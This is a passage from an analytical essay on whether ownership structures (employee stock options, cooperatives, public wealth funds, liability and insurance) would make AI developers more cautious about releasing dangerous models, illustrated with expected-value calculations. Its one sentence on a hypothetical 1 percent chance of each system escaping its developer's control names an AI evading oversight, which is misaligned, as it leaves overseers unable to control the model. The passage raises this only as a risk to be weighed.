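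Anthropic's employees now have far more at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. At the end of September, the company had about 5,300 employees, whose combined holdings were worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average at the offer price (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cautions that the figures for how this wealth is distributed among them come from models.

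Much of Anthropic employees' stake in the company is in options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that this price averaged $2.91, and that option holders had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35 percent after the company's annual results.

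The price at which an employee's stock option lets them buy shares affects how attractive a gamble looks to them. Suppose the shares trade at $83, and a hasty release would send them to either $133 or $23, with equal probability. The average is $78, so the release is a bad bet for shareholders. The table shows the value of one option to an employee who joined early and to a hypothetical recruit who can buy at $83.

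| | No release | Release succeeds | Release fails | Release on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early employee, buys at $2.91 | $80.09 | $130.09 | $20.09 | $75.09 |
| New recruit, buys at $83 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $25 |

The early employee would lose from the gamble almost exactly as a shareholder would, but the recruit would gain, because an option can't be worth less than nothing. (This counts only what the option would pay if the recruit used it immediately, since the chance of later gains gives it some value even without a release.) A company's staff may therefore disagree about whether to release a model even if they all own part of the company and agree about the release's dangers. Both calculations leave out harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the share price.

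Class E gives Anthropic's staff some formal power as well. According to thezvi, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The staff with the most votes have therefore given up part of their personal gain, although their charities still benefit from a higher share price. No other leading developer is known to link votes to charitable pledges. The listing is too recent for Class E to have been tested by a difficult release decision.

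### No member-owned developer to compare

A fair test of ownership would compare how member-owned and investor-funded developers responded to similar warnings. Balla and colleagues could make this comparison for thrifts because hundreds of each kind went through the same fall in house prices. In AI, no member-owned developer competes with the companies that made the decisions described here. Schneider's 50-member cooperative runs other organisations' models, so it can choose which model to offer its members but can't withhold a new one from the public.

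The differences among the investor-funded developers don't help much either. OpenAI has a foundation with a veto, Anthropic has a trust and Meta has one dominant shareholder, yet all three held something back in 2026. They also had different models, incidents and amounts of money. With so few companies and less than a year of decisions, it isn't possible to tell whether any of these arrangements made its developer more cautious.

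## Whether the findings would hold for a member-owned AI developer

### Who proposes it, and why

O'Neill and colleagues make the most direct argument that a collectively owned AI developer would be safer. They think competition and the pursuit of profit reward speed over safety, and that a not-for-profit laboratory would have less reason to race. They cite research suggesting that democratic and not-for-profit companies respond better to environmental problems than shareholder-owned companies do. Electric cooperatives' reliance on coal is a reason to doubt this. They also suggest an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

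In *Shared Code*, written for the Collective Intelligence Project, Schneider, Siddarth and Stein argue that companies have a poor record of dealing with the harm their technologies do to others. They are less sure that democratic control would mean more caution, because experts disagree about whether fast innovation or a careful approach is better for the public. They recommend a council of experts and ordinary people, which might hold a board seat; juries to judge how serious a model's test results are; and a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop certain violations of the company's mission. A company could adopt all of these without changing who receives its profits.

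Most other cooperative proposals are about income and control. *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* proposes giving the people who produce training data a share in the trained system and a long-term royalty from it. *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* (Tortorici, 2025) lists roles such as managing data and educating members, but none of the five is holding back a dangerous system. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article by Scholz and Esposito gives examples of restraint, but these mostly protect people who already deal with the firm. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets patients decide whether researchers may use their health data, and Animorph, a British one, refuses to profit from exploiting the dementia patients who use its tools.

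Other proposals would make the whole public an owner. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies and put it in a public fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders wants Americans to have the "ability to slow it down" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, but the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes it as a way for citizens to share in economic growth, which would not necessarily give them any say over a release.

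In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier imagines the government taking over the two companies if investors abandon them. The government could then limit the resources spent on training based on the costs and benefits to the public.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers an AI company whose shares people around the world can buy. He calls this model very imperfect but more practical than a government project or an international laboratory, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. In a discussion of the idea, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a commenter objects that it would legitimise extra influence and enormous profits for founders and early investors.

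### Doubts about ownership as a brake

B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, thinks part-ownership is the wrong focus. In Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), Cavello says relying on a stake means accepting defeat on other forms of regulation and becoming a passenger. Cavello would rather have openly available systems that communities can build on, and stronger agencies to hold the companies to account.

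Public ownership could also make regulators more lenient. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of a company the government partly owns. This conflict nearly arose in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing a government stake while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely.

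scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, explains why government stakes in banks are a poor guide here. A government that owns a bank wants it to be solvent, and so does the bank's regulator. With an AI developer, the government as owner may want to sell a profitable system that its safety regulator wants to hold back. The article adds that governments with such stakes have almost always behaved as passive owners hoping for a profit.

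Sanders's bill tries to avoid this by telling the commission to block harmful decisions, and the commission would cast all the votes from the fund's shares, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*. But the fund would also pay every American a dividend of about $1,000 a year. If a long delay reduced the companies' value by a tenth, voters would notice their dividend fall by about $100.

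### A release decision in numbers

Suppose releasing a new system would gain a developer's owners $10 million but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The firm can pay $500 million before it is bankrupt. The expected harm is $20 million, twice the gain, so society should expect a net loss from the release. Shareholders who suffer none of the harm expect to lose only $5 million (1 percent of $500 million), half their gain, so they would release the system.

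Now suppose that the developer belongs to its members, who suffer a share s of the harm. The firm pays all its victims in proportion to their losses, so members get back a share s of the $500 million. That leaves them with a share s of the other $1.5 billion, at an expected cost of 15s million. As owners, they also expect to lose the same $5 million as shareholders would. Their expected loss, in millions of dollars, is

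5 + 15s

They refuse to release the system only if this is more than 10, which means that s must be more than one third.

The same numbers give the highest chance of disaster that each group of owners would accept in return for $10 million.

| Share of the harm that falls on the owners | Expected loss at a 1 percent risk | Highest risk they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | 2% |
| One tenth | $6.5 million | 1.5% |
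| One third | $10 million | 1% |
| Half | $12.5 million | 0.8% |
| All | $20 million | 0.5% |

In this example, ownership can change the decision only if the risk is between 0.5 and 2 percent. Below that range, even owners who would suffer all the harm would release the system, and above it, even shareholders would refuse.

The example assumes that owners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. Most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, so members facing serious personal harm would probably refuse the risk at a lower share. Shareholders who invest in many companies can worry less about losing one of them.

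It also assumes that everyone knows the odds. If the developer's tests put the risk at 0.4 percent when it is really 1 percent, members would approve the release even if they would bear all the harm. AAA ratings misled WesCorp's members in much the same way.

Finally, members vote in their own interest. Some would surely care about outsiders, but so might some shareholders or founders. The electric cooperatives' record suggests that members' concern for outsiders is unreliable.

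Being not-for-profit could matter more than having members. Suppose the firm keeps nine-tenths of its profits and losses, and only a tenth reaches the members. They gain $1 million from the release and expect to lose $0.5 million as owners, plus the same $15s million as victims. They now refuse the release if s is more than about 3 percent.

A voter's choice therefore depends on how their share of the harm compares with their share of the profit. This is a problem for Bostrom's proposal, even if people all over the world buy shares. An investor with a millionth of the shares would gain $10 from the release and expect to lose $5 as an owner. If they would also suffer a billionth of the harm, their expected loss would rise by less than two cents. People with large holdings would have most of the votes and the least reason to oppose the release. One vote per member would give more weight to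 people with little to gain.

### Four possible memberships

The joined-claims explanation would apply to an AI developer if its owners were also the people its systems could harm. The table shows how far each of four possible memberships would meet that condition, and whether the explanations based on managers' incentives and limited capital would apply.

| Members | Do owners suffer the harm? | Would managers lack share options? | Would capital be limited? |
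|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Partly, but many victims would be non-users | Probably, though this makes hiring harder | Yes, severely |
| Workers | Hardly at all | Not if staff hold valuable shares | Yes, severely |
| Businesses that deploy the system | When it harms their own operations or customers | Possibly | Less so if the businesses are large |
| The whole public | Yes, except for harm abroad | Probably in a public body, not in a partly owned company | Not by much |

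Bad advice or a leak of conversations would harm the system's users, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also harm people who had never used it. If a cooperative had 30 million members in a country of 340 million people, and the harm spread evenly across the population, members would suffer about 9 percent of it. Their expected loss would be $6.3 million, so they would release the system.

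By this logic, workers have the weakest reason to refuse. A few thousand employees would suffer almost none of a harm that spread across a country, and any shares they owned would give them shareholders' incentives. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein accept that staff may not act in the public interest when a small group has a lot of money at stake. They still praise Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech firm that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it listed in 2021.

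A better argument for giving workers a vote is that they know more than other owners do. Engineers may see a worrying test result months before anyone outside the company, so they could vote against a release that any other group of owners would approve because they misjudged the risk. But the letters AI staff have signed don't show whether they would accept a delay that cost them money. Giving safety staff a protected right to publish their concerns might provide the same information without making them owners.

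Businesses that deploy AI, such as hospitals and banks, have owned shared services before. Regional banks once owned the Visa payment network, and American newspapers set up the Associated Press. The closest AI equivalent may be Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance (2026), a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it to train shared open models. A hospital that used a faulty model could injure its own patients and face lawsuits, so it would have a reason to insist on careful testing. It would have much less reason to care if a criminal used the same model against another company. The failures of the corporate credit unions also showed that professional owners don't guarantee good oversight.

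The whole public comes closest to fitting the joined-claims explanation. If half the harm fell abroad, the country's citizens would still expect to lose $12.5 million and would refuse. If the gain were $13 million, they would release the system, although the expected harm to everyone would still be $20 million. Under Sanders's bill, the public would receive only half the profits but suffer its full share of the harm, so it would have even more reason to refuse. But seven commissioners would decide, and they would answer to politicians as well as to the people at risk.

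### Managers and capital

Rasmusen's explanation, that managers are cautious because they fear for their jobs, fits the thrift evidence well but would apply less well to rare disasters. If the manager of an AI developer has a job worth $2 million more than the next-best job, a 1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $20,000. A larger bonus for releasing the system would outweigh that loss.

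Banning bonuses would help, but it may not be enough, because a manager can also lose the job by falling behind competitors. If members start leaving for a developer with a better model, those who remain may replace the manager, or the firm may close. Suppose refusing to release the system would raise the manager's chance of dismissal by 3 percentage points, and releasing it would raise that chance by 1 point. A manager who wanted only to keep the job would release it. A mutual thrift that avoided construction loans could keep making ordinary mortgages for years, but an AI developer can be less sure that people will keep using its older models.

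A member-owned developer would also have trouble hiring people, because rivals such as Anthropic offer shares that can make staff rich. Some researchers might accept much less pay to work for an organisation they trusted. If too few did, the developer could lack the people to find the flaws in its systems, even if it had good intentions.

A mutual lender keeps its capital as a buffer against losses, but an AI developer spends its capital on chips and training, so much of it would not be there to pay victims. A firm with little left to lose is also more willing to risk it. If the developer in the example could pay only $100 million, its members would refuse the release only if they suffered more than 47 percent of the harm, up from 33 percent.

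Limited capital might make a developer safer by preventing it from building the most dangerous systems. That would be a benefit if nobody else built them, but it would not show whether members would choose to hold one back.

### Early access and low prices

Members of an AI cooperative may want new models quickly and cheaply. The Inference Cooperative, which Schneider founded, lets members decide its prices. Dues start at $5 a month, and every member currently gets $15 of use, whether they pay $5 or $20. This is generous to people with less money, but a developer run the same way would have little left to spend on testing.

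Many people in the cooperative movement also think cooperatives should adopt AI faster. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which supports cooperatives that run online platforms, published *Cooperatives Should Embrace the Opportunities of AI*, though the article also warns of unpredictable effects on society. In Co-op News' *AI will change the world. Can co-ops give control to the people?*, Scholz says it will be too late if cooperatives don't start acting together. He is talking about who will control AI, but members who share his sense of urgency might find it hard to vote for a long delay.

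This can change the result in the example. If using the new system is worth $5 million to members on top of the profit, they refuse only if they suffer more than two thirds of the harm. If it is worth $10 million, they never refuse. A user-owned developer might therefore be keener to release a system than a shareholder-owned one whose owners count only the profit.

Developers often choose between releasing a system now and releasing it later, and members need less at stake to accept a delay than to reject the release altogether. Suppose that six months of extra testing would cut the original $10 million gain by $4 million and halve the risk. Members would wait if they suffer over a fifth of the harm, because halving their expected loss would then save them more than $4 million. Shareholders would save only $2.5 million, so they would not wait.

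Members might also agree to strict testing rules before they know how useful the next model will be. Such rules would be more reliable if changing them required a large majority or an outside body's consent. Otherwise, members could relax them as soon as an attractive model was ready.

### Members who do not vote

Few members voted at member-owned financial firms, which left managers largely free of members' control. An AI cooperative with millions of users would probably have the same problem, because a single vote would change very little and release decisions are hard to understand. We can infer little from Schneider's cooperative about how one with 50 million members would behave, because its members are few and talk to each other regularly.

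Weak control by members may make a bank safer, but it is less likely to make an AI developer safer if managers fear being overtaken by competitors more than they fear a disaster. The members who vote may also differ from the rest, because people who use a system for their work every day have the most reason to vote and probably the most to gain from a new version.

A jury of a few dozen people chosen by lot could solve part of this problem. The jurors would have time to question engineers, and each would have a real chance of affecting the result. Jurors drawn from the whole population rather than the membership could also speak for outsiders. But the developer would have to accept their verdict as binding, and a shareholder-owned company could do that too.

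### Paying for computing power

A member-owned developer may never face the most dangerous release decisions because it can't afford enough computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimated that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and concluded that even mid-sized economies can't keep up on their own.

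Members' dues would fall far short of Anthropic's spending. Someone who pays the Inference Cooperative $15 a month contributes $180 a year. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases falling due within a year, and covering them would take about 390 million such members, even if serving those members cost nothing. Schneider chose to run existing models because that needs no large upfront investment.

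Cooperatives have had more success with smaller systems. In Co-op News' *Looking to a mutual future for AI and digital*, Melissa Terras describes Transkribus, which transcribes handwriting, has half a million users and developed its technology with €10 million from the European Union. The article also mentions Poptel, a British internet cooperative that ran out of capital in 2002. Transkribus shows that a developer with engaged members can build something useful, but deciding whether to release a transcription program is different from deciding whether to release one that can break into computers.

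A member-owned developer could sell shares to outsiders while its members kept control, as some mutual thrifts have done. This might make the members more cautious. If investors bought a 49 percent share of the profits and losses but got no votes, members would gain only $5.1 million from the release in the example. They would refuse the release if they suffered more than 17 percent of the harm, compared with 33 percent when they received all the profits.

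Investors might not accept those terms, though. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein say that investors are still wary of companies controlled by trusts, and they would probably be wary of companies controlled by members too. A supplier of computing power could also gain influence without votes, because the developer would depend on it to operate. The thrifts that sold minority stakes are only weak evidence that members would stay in control, since none of them needed nearly as much outside money as an AI developer would.

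Organisations could instead pool their resources, as the AI Alliance intends to do with Project Tapestry, whose members would train a shared model while keeping their own data. The Alliance plans to make the model open so that members can adapt it, which would protect them from depending on one company. The members who care most about independence may therefore support an open release, even though nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

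### A cautious developer could be overtaken

A cautious developer may lose its users to a rival and achieve nothing. Lawfare quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even if one developer acts responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster.

In the example, suppose that a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous system, and that two such systems would do no more harm than one. If the members refuse, they still avoid losing $5 million as owners, but they can't avoid the loss they expect to suffer as victims. They would be giving up $10 million to save $5 million, so they release the system however much of the harm falls on them. If the rival will release its system with probability q, they refuse only if

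5 + 15s(1 − q) > 10

If q is one half, members would refuse the release only if they suffered more than two thirds of the harm. If q is above two thirds, even a developer owned by the whole public would go ahead. Its release would look as reckless as one by a shareholder-owned developer, even though its owners would have strong reason to want the danger gone.

This objection is strongest when the danger comes from the technology being available at all, as with a model that anyone could use to plan an attack. It is weaker for accidents that depend on one developer's mistakes. If each system has its own 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, refusing to release one removes that system's risk even if a rival still releases its own.

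Refusing riskier business could still send it to less careful firms, just as cooperative banks may push competitors into riskier lending. The banking evidence was mixed, and AI users may be able to switch more easily than borrowers. A cooperative with a few million loyal users would therefore make its own products safer, but the industry as a whole might not become safer.

An agreement or a law that covers all developers would lower the chance that a rival goes ahead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and regulatory guidance that would help companies coordinate on safety. O'Neill and colleagues' plan to convert all the core laboratories is also less open to this objection than founding one cautious cooperative, although it would not bind developers in countries that didn't take part.

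### Liability and compulsory insurance

A law could make shareholders refuse the release without changing who owns the company. They go ahead in the example because they can lose no more than $500 million. If the law required them to insure against another $500 million of harm, at its expected cost of $5 million, their total expected loss would be $10 million and they would no longer gain from the release. Insurance against the full harm would cost $15 million and make the release a clear loss.

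Insurance would discourage a dangerous release only if the insurer charged more for it. If the premium were the same whatever the developer did, it would give shareholders no reason to hold back, which is the problem with deposit insurance that doesn't charge for risk. The insurer would therefore need to inspect the system, and would find the odds of an accident as hard to estimate as everyone else does. Developers could also promise to pay for each other's accidents, as nuclear operators do, which would increase the money available to victims.

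Liability has an important advantage over member ownership because it can protect people who would never qualify as members, including those in other countries, and doesn't depend on them voting. But a victim has to show that the system caused the harm, which may be hard after a cyberattack that involved several tools. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, the European Union's new rules remove another obstacle by treating AI systems as products under no-fault liability, so a person harmed by a defective system does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

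Neither liability nor insurance works well against a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose that the harm is $2 trillion and the chance of it is 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is $20 million, but shareholders of a firm that can pay at most $500 million expect to lose only $5,000. Members would refuse the release if they suffered more than about half of the harm, because they would bear it whether or not the firm could compensate them. The theoretical case for broad public ownership is strongest for such disasters, though their odds are also the hardest to estimate.

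A publicly owned developer could still be liable for the harm it causes. But a government that owned half of the developer would bear half of the shareholders' losses from any damages the developer paid, which would give the government a reason to limit victims' claims. The Tech Policy Press article therefore argues that no public stake should come with a waiver of liability or protection from safety regulation.
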